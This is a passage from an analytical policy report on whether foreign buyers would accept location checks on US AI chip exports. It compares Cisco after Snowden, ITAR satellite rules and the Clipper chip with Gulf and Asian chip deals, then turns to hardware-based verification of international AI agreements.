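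Cisco's orders in Brazil fell by a quarter after reports in September 2013 that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff and the state oil company, Petrobras. Distrust may explain some of the drop, but Brazil's economy was also slowing. Cisco said in May 2014 that its declines in Brazil and Russia matched what its customers and competitors were seeing. Its Russian orders were already down 30% before Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, but Western sanctions and a falling rouble make the later figures hard to interpret.

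The fall in Cisco's orders from China stood out only in the second half of 2014. In the quarter to October, orders from China fell 33%, while those from India grew and those from other emerging countries in Asia fell 15%, according to Cisco's *Q1 2015 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2014). One quarter earlier, orders from those other Asian countries had fallen 34%, compared with 23% for China, according to Cisco's *Q4 2014 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2014). Using those countries as a comparison group would therefore imply that something specific to China raised Cisco's orders by 11 percentage points in one quarter and cut them by 18 in the next. The figures are too erratic to support any precise estimate.

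Either the photograph of the Cisco box or the quarrel over US hacking charges could have put off Chinese buyers, since both date from May 2014. That month, Greenwald published the photograph in his book, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China announced that it would vet technology products for security risks.

### Brands removed from China's procurement lists

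The Chinese government's procurement lists are more direct evidence of official policy. *China drops leading tech brands for state purchases*, a Reuters analysis (Carsten, 2015), found that Cisco had 60 products on the central government's approved list in 2012 and none by late 2014. Apple, Citrix and Intel's security business McAfee had also disappeared from the list. The number of approved foreign brands fell by a third. Fewer than half of those with security-related products remained, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco, Apple, Citrix products no longer welcome on Chinese government systems*.

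That sharper cut in security products is what one would expect if officials feared spying. But Shine's *Government drops foreign brands* reports that the list also grew by more than 2,000 products in two years, to just under 5,000, and that nearly all the additions came from Chinese companies. The procurement agency gave several reasons for the changes, including a preference for local manufacturing, according to PCR's *Cisco, Apple, Intel and more pulled from the Central Government Procurement Center* (2015).

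The list covered smaller direct purchases. Republikein's *China drops leading tech brands for certain state purchases* explains that central government bodies could still buy unlisted products through competitive tenders, so some headlines were wrong to call absence from the list a ban. Cisco insisted that it could sell to every kind of customer in China, including the government. An Intel spokesperson told Fortune (2015) that McAfee hadn't applied to be on that year's list, so its absence may not have been an expulsion.

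### Other reasons for Cisco's losses in China

China had begun replacing foreign equipment well before Snowden. Rules from 2007 required operators of sensitive computer systems to use security products made by Chinese companies and based on Chinese intellectual property. Around 2009 the internet company Alibaba started removing IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage from its systems, partly to save money, and other Chinese companies later did the same.

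Chinese buyers may also have been retaliating for American treatment of Huawei. In October 2012 the US House Intelligence Committee urged American companies not to buy from Huawei or its Chinese competitor ZTE. That month, Chinese media reported that the state-owned carrier China Unicom had replaced Cisco routers in an important part of its network in Wuxi. This was eight months before the first Snowden article. Cisco's Chinese orders fell in the quarter to July 2013, though Snowden's disclosures began partway through that quarter and may have contributed.

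Cisco was also struggling with ordinary competition. In May 2014 Chambers described price pressure in switches for office networks, where Huawei and HP were competing aggressively, according to IT Europa. Telecoms carriers were buying less from Cisco in most regions, and some customers were waiting for its new generation of routers. Whatever Chinese carriers thought of the NSA, Huawei could offer them equipment that was good enough and usually cheaper.

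These causes also strengthened one another, so any fixed division of the loss among them would be artificial. A Chinese official who already wanted carriers to buy from Huawei could use Snowden's documents to persuade reluctant managers, much as the Cyberspace Administration later cited American tracking plans against the H20. The disclosures probably made China replace Cisco faster, but distrust alone does not seem to explain the loss, since Cisco did not lose a similar share of its business in Germany.

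### Revenue and the forecasts of 2013

Cisco's total revenue fell by much less than its Chinese orders. Cisco (2014) reported revenue of $47.1 billion for the year to July 2014, down 3% from $48.6 billion. Growth returned in the next quarter. A year later, quarterly sales were up 3.9% to $12.8 billion (Vanian, 2015). Converge Digest reported that orders from Asia, including China and Japan, rose 9% in the quarter to October 2015. Cisco (2016) said that its emerging markets had grown for three quarters in a row before slowing again in mid-2016. These regional figures don't show that Cisco recovered in China.

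Forecasters had expected much greater damage in cloud computing, where customers store their data on a provider's machines. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2013), a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud companies could lose $22–35 billion in revenue by 2016. The top figure was based on a loss of 20% of their potential foreign revenue. *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, from the research firm Forrester, soon put the possible loss at $180 billion, or a quarter of IT service providers' revenue. That estimate included customers and providers that ITIF had left out, and it depended on customers caring more about spying than about the benefits of the cloud.

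That assumption was wrong for most customers. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016, according to its annual reports. Even ITIF's lower estimate was nearly as large as Amazon's total cloud revenue from 2014 to 2016, about $25 billion. American providers may still have lost billions, because their foreign revenue could have grown quickly and still been lower than it would have been without the disclosures. But a loss of a quarter of the industry's revenue would have been easy to notice.

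According to Fortune (2015), ITIF raised its forecast in June 2015, saying the losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion. It gave no new total, so nobody could check the revised claim.

The best-known econometric work on the disclosures measured Google searches, not sales. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared searches in the United States and ten other countries before and after June 2013, and found fewer searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. So people abroad did change their behaviour, at least when doing so was easy. Cisco's order figures can't isolate the effect of distrust on purchases, because they also reflect currencies, sanctions and product cycles. A study that could would need to follow similar customers in the same country, some buying from American companies and some not.

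A cloud service designed for distrustful customers also sold poorly. In 2015 Microsoft announced a German version of its cloud in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom would control access to customers' data, so that American authorities could not simply order Microsoft to hand it over. The German version cost more than the ordinary service and had fewer features. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018, saying customers' needs had changed.

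Some governments did turn away from US suppliers. Germany's interior ministry announced in June 2014 that it would end a contract with Verizon, the American telecoms company, citing ties between foreign intelligence agencies and companies. In December 2013 Brazil chose Swedish Gripen fighter jets over Boeing's F/A-18, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA affair had ruined Boeing's chances. The Gripen was also cheaper and came with more technology transfer. Both governments had an alternative supplier that could do the job about as well.

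### Commercial satellites after 1999

Foreign buyers of American satellites objected to US export licensing, though they had no particular reason to fear American spying. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in 1996, two American companies helped investigate the failure, and members of Congress accused them of improving China's missiles. Congress responded with a law that moved commercial communications satellites back onto the list of controlled weapons in March 1999. The State Department, which runs that list, then licensed satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

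An operator that bought an American satellite now needed US approval at several stages. Its engineers and insurers might have to wait months for permission to discuss technical details with the manufacturer. ITAR also applied to parts, so a French company that put one controlled American component in a satellite needed US permission to export the whole satellite. That permission was effectively unavailable for launches in China.

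Alcatel Space, a French company that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, designed a version of its satellite that it advertised as free of parts controlled under ITAR, the US arms export rules. Chinese rockets launched about half a dozen of these satellites from 2005 to 2012. Most belonged to Chinese or Hong Kong operators, but an Indonesian company and the European operator Eutelsat also bought them, which gave them access to cheaper launches.

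The American share of the market fell, though estimates of the fall vary with what is counted. Ryan Zelnio wrote in The Space Review in 2006 that American companies averaged 83% of the market before 1999 and 50% afterwards. Industry figures based on manufacturing revenue show a decline from just over 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% in the following decade. American companies told a Commerce Department and Air Force survey in 2007 that export controls had cost them roughly $600 million a year in foreign sales, though companies that want looser rules have an incentive to blame the rules for lost orders.

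ITAR wasn't the only thing that changed around 1999. The telecoms boom ended soon afterwards, and operators ordered fewer satellites. European manufacturers had merged into larger companies, with help from their governments. The market was also small enough for a few orders to shift market shares noticeably. If operators order 20 large satellites in a year and buy three from Alcatel instead of Boeing, the American share drops by 15 percentage points. Some decline was likely even without the new rules, since an 83% share had little room to grow.

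The ITAR-free satellites explain only part of the European gain, because Chinese rockets launched fewer than one of them a year on average. Most of the satellites Europe sold still contained American parts. Buyers apparently accepted some American control over a European satellite, or didn't think about it, as long as the French seller handled the paperwork.

China also began selling its own satellites. It launched one for Nigeria in 2007, which failed after about 18 months, and one for Venezuela in 2008. Both packages included the launch and training. China's space programme had wanted to build such satellites long before 1999, but the American rules left Chinese operators with fewer foreign suppliers and gave Chinese engineers a more secure home market. Jensen Huang makes the same argument about Huawei.

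Reforming the satellite rules took 15 years. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments concluded that most communications satellites could safely come off the weapons list. Congress agreed in a law that President Obama signed in January 2013, and the change took effect in November 2014. Exports to China remained banned. By then the French company Thales Alenia had already stopped offering its supposedly ITAR-free satellites. Aeroflex, an American supplier, had admitted in 2013 to exporting controlled parts without the right licences, and some of those parts had ended up in the French satellites. Foreign buyers had kept considering American satellites under the old rules, even when they found the licensing a nuisance, and the American manufacturer Space Systems/Loral had won many foreign orders.

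### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip of 1993 is the only one of these products in which American access was an official, built-in feature. The government wanted people to have strong encryption for phone calls but also wanted police to be able to listen with legal authorization. Its solution was *key escrow*, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. It worked like this:

1. Each chip received a serial number and its own secret key at the factory. The government split the key into two parts. The Commerce Department's standards agency kept one and the Treasury kept the other.
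2. When two people made a secure call, their phones agreed on a new session key and encrypted the conversation with it.
3. Each chip also sent a "law enforcement access field". This contained the session key, encrypted with the chip's own key, along with the serial number and a 16-bit checksum.
4. Police who recorded the call could read the serial number with a master key, obtain both parts of the chip's key, recover the session key and decrypt the conversation.

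A receiving chip worked only if the access field had a valid checksum. Matt Blaze's method of cheating, which David Reber and Luke O'Grady later cited, was to try random fields until the chip accepted one. The checksum was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values, so at roughly 0.04 seconds per attempt this took about 42 minutes on average. The resulting field contained no usable key for the police.

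The Clipper chip had found few customers even before Blaze published his findings in 1994. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts couldn't test it properly. In a Time/CNN poll that year, 80% of Americans who gave a view opposed the plan. Foreign buyers had a more basic objection, because two US government agencies held the keys and no foreign court or ministry had any say in their use. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of AT&T's Clipper phones itself to try to create a market.

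Buyers lost nothing by refusing Clipper, since they had no Clipper equipment to replace and could keep using their existing encryption, or none. Much of the alternative encryption was American, including the free program PGP, which had spread abroad despite US export controls. Clipper's failure therefore did not mean that a foreign competitor gained a sale.

Foreign companies gained more from those export controls, which kept American companies from freely selling strong encryption abroad for most of the 1990s. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. The count shows that foreign alternatives existed, but it doesn't measure how many people bought them or whether the controls had created them. The US government removed most of the restrictions in 2000.

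Buying from a neutral country didn't always protect customers either. During the twentieth century, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments that wanted to avoid American spying. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA had secretly owned the company for decades, at first jointly with West German intelligence, and had rigged its machines.

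### How AI chips compare

The table sets these cases beside AI chips subject to a location check.

| | Equal rival product | Cost of switching | What the US could get | Typical buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco equipment, 2013 | Yes, for many uses | Moderate | Access to communications, through secret operations | Companies, carriers and governments |
| Satellites, 1999 | Yes, from Europe | Low for each new satellite | A veto over exports and launches | Satellite operators, some state-owned |
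| Clipper chip, 1993 | Yes, often American | Almost none | Access to conversations | Companies and individuals, but mostly the US government in practice |
| AI chips, 2026 | Not in large quantities | High for software written for CUDA | Location, or the results of an audit | Mostly companies, some with state owners |

The biggest difference with AI chips is that buyers have no equally good alternative. Chinese carriers could replace a Cisco router with one from Huawei, and a satellite operator could buy a product in France that was as good as one from California. A cloud company in Jakarta that rejects Nvidia's chips today would have to accept weaker ones from Huawei, which has few to spare. European customers who had no equally good alternative to Amazon's cloud kept buying it despite PRISM. That is probably the closest match to AI chips in the near future, and it suggests that most private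 buyers would complain about a location check but accept it.

For now, leaving Nvidia is also harder than leaving Cisco was. Routers from different companies can exchange data through common standards, so a carrier could replace Cisco one site at a time. An AI company that leaves Nvidia has to rework its software. But a data centre that only runs finished models has less software to rework than one that trains them, and Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's for running models than for training them. If a location check drives customers away from Nvidia, these data centres will probably leave first.

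A location check also reveals far less than Clipper or the NSA's implants did. Clipper let the government hear what a customer said, whereas a signed reply to a landmark server shows only roughly where a chip is. Buyers who understand this should object less. The satellite case is a reason not to count on that too heavily, though, because operators turned to European suppliers over delays and vetoes, which gave Washington no access to their communications. On that evidence, November's licence requirement for chips bound for countries such as Thailand could drive away more buyers than the location check would. The satellite case also strengthens the argument that location checks could help sales if they made licences faster.

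Governments dropped US suppliers more readily than companies did. China took Cisco's products off its procurement list, Germany dropped Verizon, and Brazil passed over Boeing. Meanwhile, German businesses bought more from Cisco, and companies around the world moved to American cloud services. A state has more secrets to protect from another state, and it can make its agencies pay extra for a domestic product. State buyers of AI chips are therefore more likely than private ones to refuse a tracked chip, but how many sales would be lost depends on how much of the market state buyers control.

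These cases also show that buyers can take years to switch suppliers. The first ITAR-free satellite launched six years after the satellite rules of 1999, even though Alcatel was already an experienced manufacturer. If a mandate took effect in 2027 and Huawei needed as long to build up exports, the main losses would come after 2033. Congress would see little sign of them in Nvidia's sales during the first year or two.

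## Whether Gulf and Asian buyers accept security conditions

Some of the largest buyers in the Persian Gulf have agreed to American conditions much stricter than a location check. In Southeast Asia, Singapore's government is offering to help Washington enforce its rules, and a company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia says it will install the tracking software if that gets its customers approved. But a buyer that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips in 2026 has to buy American ones, and may be accepting terms it would refuse if Huawei could fill the same order.

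### G42's break with Huawei

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, used to buy Huawei equipment and owned shares in ByteDance. American officials worried that US technology could reach China through it. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work closely with both American and Chinese partners. G42 got rid of the Huawei equipment and the ByteDance stake in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board.

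Accepting a location check is a much smaller concession than G42's, because an operator that accepts one can still buy from any supplier. G42 replaced working equipment and gave up Huawei, the supplier it would need if Washington ever cut it off. It did this well over a year before the US government approved its large order of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Xiao's explanation suggests that G42 wanted to keep its access to American technology, not that it had come to distrust Huawei.

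### Gulf chip deals in 2025 and 2026

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to cooperate on AI and announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there.

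*Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported on 19 November that the first approvals allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

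| Date | Buyer | Number of chips | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 | Security and reporting requirements |
| November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 | Security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No number stated | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| October 2026 | Humain (a plan announced with Nvidia) | About 27,000 | Installation in phases from late 2026 |
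| November 2026 | Qatar | 300,000 | Up to 200,000 in data centres that American companies own |

Commerce described the 2025 requirements as "rigorous" and said that BIS was "engaging" with G42 and Humain about them. The requirements could be anything from a quarterly inventory to continuous monitoring, so the approvals are poor evidence of what location checks the two companies would accept.

BIS published the full July 2026 terms in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Everyone else there still needs one. The rule relies on a list of approved recipients, the UAE's own export controls, and an American export control officer who works in the country with Emirati authorities. It does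 not mention location checks or Huawei.

Saudi Arabia has less secure access. Humain holds a licence that Washington can revoke for a specific product or user. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM in *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) that the licence "may be ephemeral". Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, so Washington evidently didn't make Humain's approval depend on the whole country dropping Chinese suppliers.

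Qatar's deal of 23 November 2026 is the largest, worth tens of billions of dollars according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). QAI, the state-owned AI company, gets the chips that don't go to American-owned sites, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). That could be as little as a third of the total. Humain's latest plan has a similar split, with 50 of its 84 megawatts reserved for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The headline totals exaggerate how many chips Gulf-owned companies have accepted under these conditions, because they include chips for American companies, which are unlikely to switch to Huawei over a location check.

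The Gulf deals give some support to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's argument that officials will approve more exports if they can check where the chips go. The US government had blocked large shipments to the region because it feared that the chips would end up in China, and it began approving them once buyers took on security duties. But the approvals could have other explanations. The July rule also cites two things that a small cloud company in Bangkok could not offer: the UAE's help in the war against Iran and its investments in the United States, which the rule values at more than $1 trillion.

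### Where G42 has more to lose

Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approved status if they don't become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Becoming a US company would change G42 far more than any tracker would. The rule doesn't define the term, and American export control lawyers told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a clause. Incorporating in Delaware might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale.

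G42 says it will comply with all applicable requirements, but American ownership would damage part of its business. It sells what it calls "sovereign AI" to governments and important industries in the Middle East and Africa, which use its computers while keeping legal and political control over their work. Under American ownership, G42 would have to obey US warrants for data stored in any country. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise the core pitch".

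A location check doesn't create this problem. If an African health ministry rents G42's chips, an outsider learns from the check only that those chips are still in Abu Dhabi, whereas US authorities could use a warrant to get the patients' records. Gulf companies seem to regard American chips as compatible with local control of data. When Humain switched on a cluster of AMD chips in August, it and its American partners promised customers "greater control over where their data resides" (The National, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, 2026).

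Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep G42's current status without restructuring the company. Abu Dhabi has some bargaining power because Microsoft has invested in G42 and Emirati funds have invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Most buyers of AI chips lack comparable bargaining power, so the terms G42 gets may be a poor guide to what others could negotiate.

### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's government has become much more willing to help with American enforcement. In February 2025, one of its ministers told parliament that the country had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. In late November 2026, after the United States put Singapore on its list of countries with a high risk of diversion, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government was trying to "work out a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". He had already offered to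 facilitate American checks on companies and on how they use advanced chips, according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*.

Wong's offer goes beyond the Chip Security Act, which would place duties on exporters, not foreign governments. But he was speaking for a trading hub whose data-centre companies had just lost their supply of Nvidia servers, so he had good reason to be accommodating. His offer also doesn't show what those companies think of the checks.

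Malaysia began cooperating earlier and received little in return. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance American AI chips would need a permit and would have to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule addressed smuggling out of Malaysia but not chip rentals inside the country.

Sixteen months later, Washington put Malaysia on the same list as Singapore. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, explained why in The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question," he said, because Washington also needs to know who can use it remotely. He promised that trustworthy buyers would keep their access. A Malaysian official could still conclude that accepting one American condition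 doesn't prevent another, and critics of the Chip Security Act say foreign buyers fear this.

### Indonesia, Vietnam and India

Some Asian data centres rely on Chinese tenants, so a rule about who may rent chips affects them more than a rule about where the chips are. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a data centre in Jakarta where the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had installed about 2,300 Blackwell chips for use by a Shanghai AI company. A location check would only have confirmed that the chips were in Jakarta.

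Vietnam buys technology from both the United States and China. FPT, a large Vietnamese technology company, built its AI data centres around Nvidia's chips. But Reuters reported in late 2025 that Huawei and ZTE had won contracts for Vietnam's 5G networks, soon after President Trump announced high tariffs on Vietnamese goods. Vietnam had largely kept the two companies out for years. The contracts were small, but they suggest that Vietnam will buy Chinese equipment when it is competitive and relations with Washington worsen.

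India's purchases are less informative about whether buyers accept security conditions, because India has its own reasons to avoid Huawei. An Indian buyer may accept an American location check because it distrusts China more than the United States. After a deadly border clash with China in 2020, India required bidders from neighbouring countries to register and pass security screening before they could win government contracts. When its government arranged for more than 18,000 AI chips for researchers and start-ups in early 2025, most were Nvidia's, with some from AMD and Intel.

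### How neoclouds received Nvidia's requirement

Nvidia introduced its tracking requirement in stages. In early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Operators could presumably still buy chips without partner status. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require non-US neoclouds in general to use the software.

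The wording leaves some doubt about who has to comply. CBS News and IANS say the rule covers "some" or "certain" overseas cloud providers. It's unclear whether Nvidia counts state-backed companies such as G42 and Humain as neoclouds, although both rent out computing power. American-owned data centres abroad appear to be exempt.

Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional base in Malaysia, gave the most direct reaction. He told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that if promising to install the software helped his customers get approved, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". He complained instead about the licence rules, which he said put honest customers through "an entirely new layer of compliance" and risked "vilifying an entire region".

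An executive at a cloud company who spoke to the Financial Times had the same priorities as Rudometkin, who represents an American seller and might be more relaxed than his customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* quotes the executive as saying that nobody knew how to apply for the new licences as the 90-day deadline approached, which was causing "sheer chaos in the region". The Singapore company Aolani, which had a deal to provide computing power to ByteDance, was reportedly losing about $500 million of financing because lenders doubted that the servers would arrive.

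Compared with that, free monitoring software is a small burden. Nvidia also publishes the tool as open source, so an operator's engineers can read its code, although that doesn't tell them everything about the software inside the chip. Still, the lack of public complaints about tracking in the first days after the announcement is weak evidence of consent, because a company waiting for a US licence has good reason not to criticize American security measures under its own name.

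### Huawei's offers outside China

Huawei's known offers have been far smaller than the Gulf deals. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about its older Ascend 910B, in quantities in the low thousands. It hadn't completed a sale, and the UAE had shown no interest. Huawei also offered remote access to a system in China that uses the better 910C, because it didn't have enough of those chips to export. That November, the head of its South Korean business said Huawei planned to start selling AI chips there in 2026.

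The difference in scale is even larger when measured in computing power. A shipment of 3,000 910Bs matches the peak speed of about 1,000 Nvidia H100s, while the 35,000 Blackwells approved for G42 match at least 70,000. If Qatar's 300,000 chips are also at least twice as fast as an H100, they are equivalent to 600,000 or more H100s, which is over two thirds of the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Huawei couldn't have filled that order without cutting off most of its Chinese customers for months.

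Malaysia came closest to a public commitment to use Huawei's AI chips. On 19 May 2025, deputy communications minister Teo Nie Ching announced that the country would deploy 3,000 servers with Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026 through a local company called Skyvast. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without giving a reason. The trade ministry then described the project as a private initiative that the government had not endorsed, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

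American pressure may explain the retreat. On 13 May BIS had warned that using Ascend chips could break US export controls, reasoning that Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without the necessary licence. BIS first said this applied anywhere in the world, but soon softened the wording. A Malaysian company that bought Huawei's servers therefore risked punishment from the same government that decided whether it could buy Nvidia's. Other buyers may also be avoiding Huawei for this reason, even if they dislike American conditions and could accept a slower chip.

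### Willing buyers or buyers without a choice

The UAE has refused American conditions when it had an alternative. In January 2021 it signed an agreement to buy 50 F-35 fighter jets. Washington then pressed it to remove Huawei from its 5G networks and to accept limits on how it used the aircraft. In December, less than two weeks after ordering 80 French Rafale fighters, the UAE suspended the talks, and an official cited "sovereign operational restrictions" as one reason. The Rafale is less advanced than the F-35, and both sides said the two purchases were separate, but the UAE knew it would have modern aircraft either way.

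Two years later, G42 gave up Huawei for the sake of American technology. The outcome was probably different this time because France could sell the UAE a good fighter, while nobody outside the United States could sell it enough good AI chips, and not because the UAE's government had become much more tolerant of American demands. No rival matches Blackwell for training, and even the American alternatives from AMD and Qualcomm need the same US approvals, as EnterpriseAM points out.

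But this comparison concerns conditions that are burdensome to accept. Limits on flying a fighter jet matter in a war, and replacing a 5G network is expensive. Reporting a chip's location is a very small burden for an honest operator. The complaints from Southeast Asia are about delayed licences and lost financing, and G42's difficulty is with ownership. So both explanations may be right about different conditions. Most private buyers probably don't mind a location check much, but accept supplier bans and limits on their tenants because they have no alternative. Governments may be warier than private buyers, even of the location check.

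### What would tell them apart

AMD's sales offer a way to test whether neoclouds object to Nvidia's new tracking requirement, without relying on Huawei. AMD's advanced chips also need US licences, but its customers don't have to run Fleet Intelligence, so more neoclouds should try AMD if they dislike being tracked. Buyers that Nvidia doesn't track, such as universities and ministries, would provide a comparison. For example, if AMD's share of new orders rose from 10% to 15% among neoclouds and from 10% to 14% among the other buyers in the same countries, tracking would explain about one percentage point of the increase among neoclouds. The test would stop working if AMD adopted a similar requirement or the Chip Security Act imposed one on both companies.

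A buyer's choice of backup supplier would also indicate which risk worries it. Humain runs chips from three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. That protects it if Nvidia raises prices or can't deliver, but not if the US government revokes Humain's export licence. A company worried about losing its licence would want a small Huawei cluster too, and would pay engineers to keep its software working on both Huawei and American chips. Such orders would be a warning sign even if they were too small to affect Nvidia's sales.

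Buyers who mind the checks might also ask for local control over them, such as having their own government hold the location records or having inspectors come from their own country. Singapore's negotiations over an enforcement mechanism could show whether it wants such control. If it lets American officials collect the data directly and no company objects, that would suggest location reports don't worry people much.

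The clearest evidence would be buyers' choices once China exports AI chips in volume. Even then, buyers might switch to Huawei only because its chips were cheap. Stronger evidence would be buyers paying more, or accepting a slower chip, to avoid an American security condition. Under Epoch AI's very optimistic forecast, Chinese chipmakers might have chips to spare for such customers by about 2030. Until then, continued orders from the Gulf and Southeast Asia will be better evidence of Nvidia's lead than of buyers' trust in the company.

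## What Chinese-made chips mean for verifying AI agreements

Many proposals for verifying international AI agreements by monitoring chips assume that a few American and allied companies supply those chips. That assumption weakens as China makes more of its own. Whether this kind of verification can still work depends on how much it relies on American control of supply and how much on Chinese cooperation.

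### What changes when Huawei makes the chip

The US government can order Nvidia to add a location check to the chips it exports, but it can't order Huawei to do the same. Huawei's chips could still support verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists Huawei among the companies that have built or announced versions of confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it and can prove what program produced a result. But the proof depends on a secret key in a chip that Huawei designed. An American inspector who received a reply apparently from an Ascend chip in Chengdu would know only that the sender had the right key. If Huawei had kept a copy of the key, the reply could have come from another machine.

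The maker also normally decides which firmware a chip will accept, so an inspector who relied on a Huawei chip's log of its own work would be trusting software that Huawei could change. Baker and colleagues suggest that a maker could hand this control to the inspecting side, but Huawei would have to agree.

Outsiders also know less about who buys Chinese chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to named owners (these are probably H100-equivalents, not individual chips). Epoch AI assigned another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Some of those chips are American, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts Nvidia's legal sales to China in the same category as Huawei's chips. Still, US officials can demand customer records from Nvidia but not from Huawei.

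Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and halt production at any factory they can't track. They consider this feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. Their count of memory makers omits CXMT, which now makes some high-bandwidth memory for Huawei. Inspectors would also need access to CXMT and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and only Beijing could grant it.

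However, an agreement that bound both countries would need something besides checks built into the chip, even if China had never made its own chips. A Chinese owner can refuse to run a location check on an Nvidia chip it already has. And if Beijing wanted to check on American companies, it would have as little reason to trust Nvidia's keys as Washington has to trust Huawei's. Baker and colleagues count distrust of suppliers among the severe problems with any built-in check, especially between the US and China.

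### What China could still agree to

Counting chips in a data centre works equally well whoever made them. Scher and Thiergart say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that governments could begin physical inspections immediately. China would declare its data centres, and inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

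Finding chips that China didn't declare is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a census based on chipmakers' records, though they warn that a government could get its companies to falsify them. Inspectors could compare Huawei's figures with SMIC's and CXMT's, but all three answer to the same government.

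Inspectors could check what the declared chips are doing by attaching devices to the equipment around them. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Suppose the operator of a data centre with 20,000 Ascend chips declares that they spent a month answering chatbot users. Inspectors would use the power readings to estimate how much computing the chips did. They would also rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. If the declared work accounted for only 60% of the estimated total, the operator would have to explain the other 40%.

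Some versions of these devices could go on existing chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could evade them until researchers make substantial progress. They suggest also relying on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Those methods need less new technology, and intelligence agencies don't need China's permission.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

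The main proposal for a device that rival governments could both trust is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which they call the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through it. To check a limit on the size of training runs, it could work roughly like this:

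1. Each guarantee processor records how much computing its AI chip contributes to a training run.
2. The guarantee processors in the data centre exchange authenticated messages and add up the total.
3. They sign a statement that the total was below the limit, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model.
4. If someone tries to open an enclosure, it erases the signing key, and that chip's statements no longer count.

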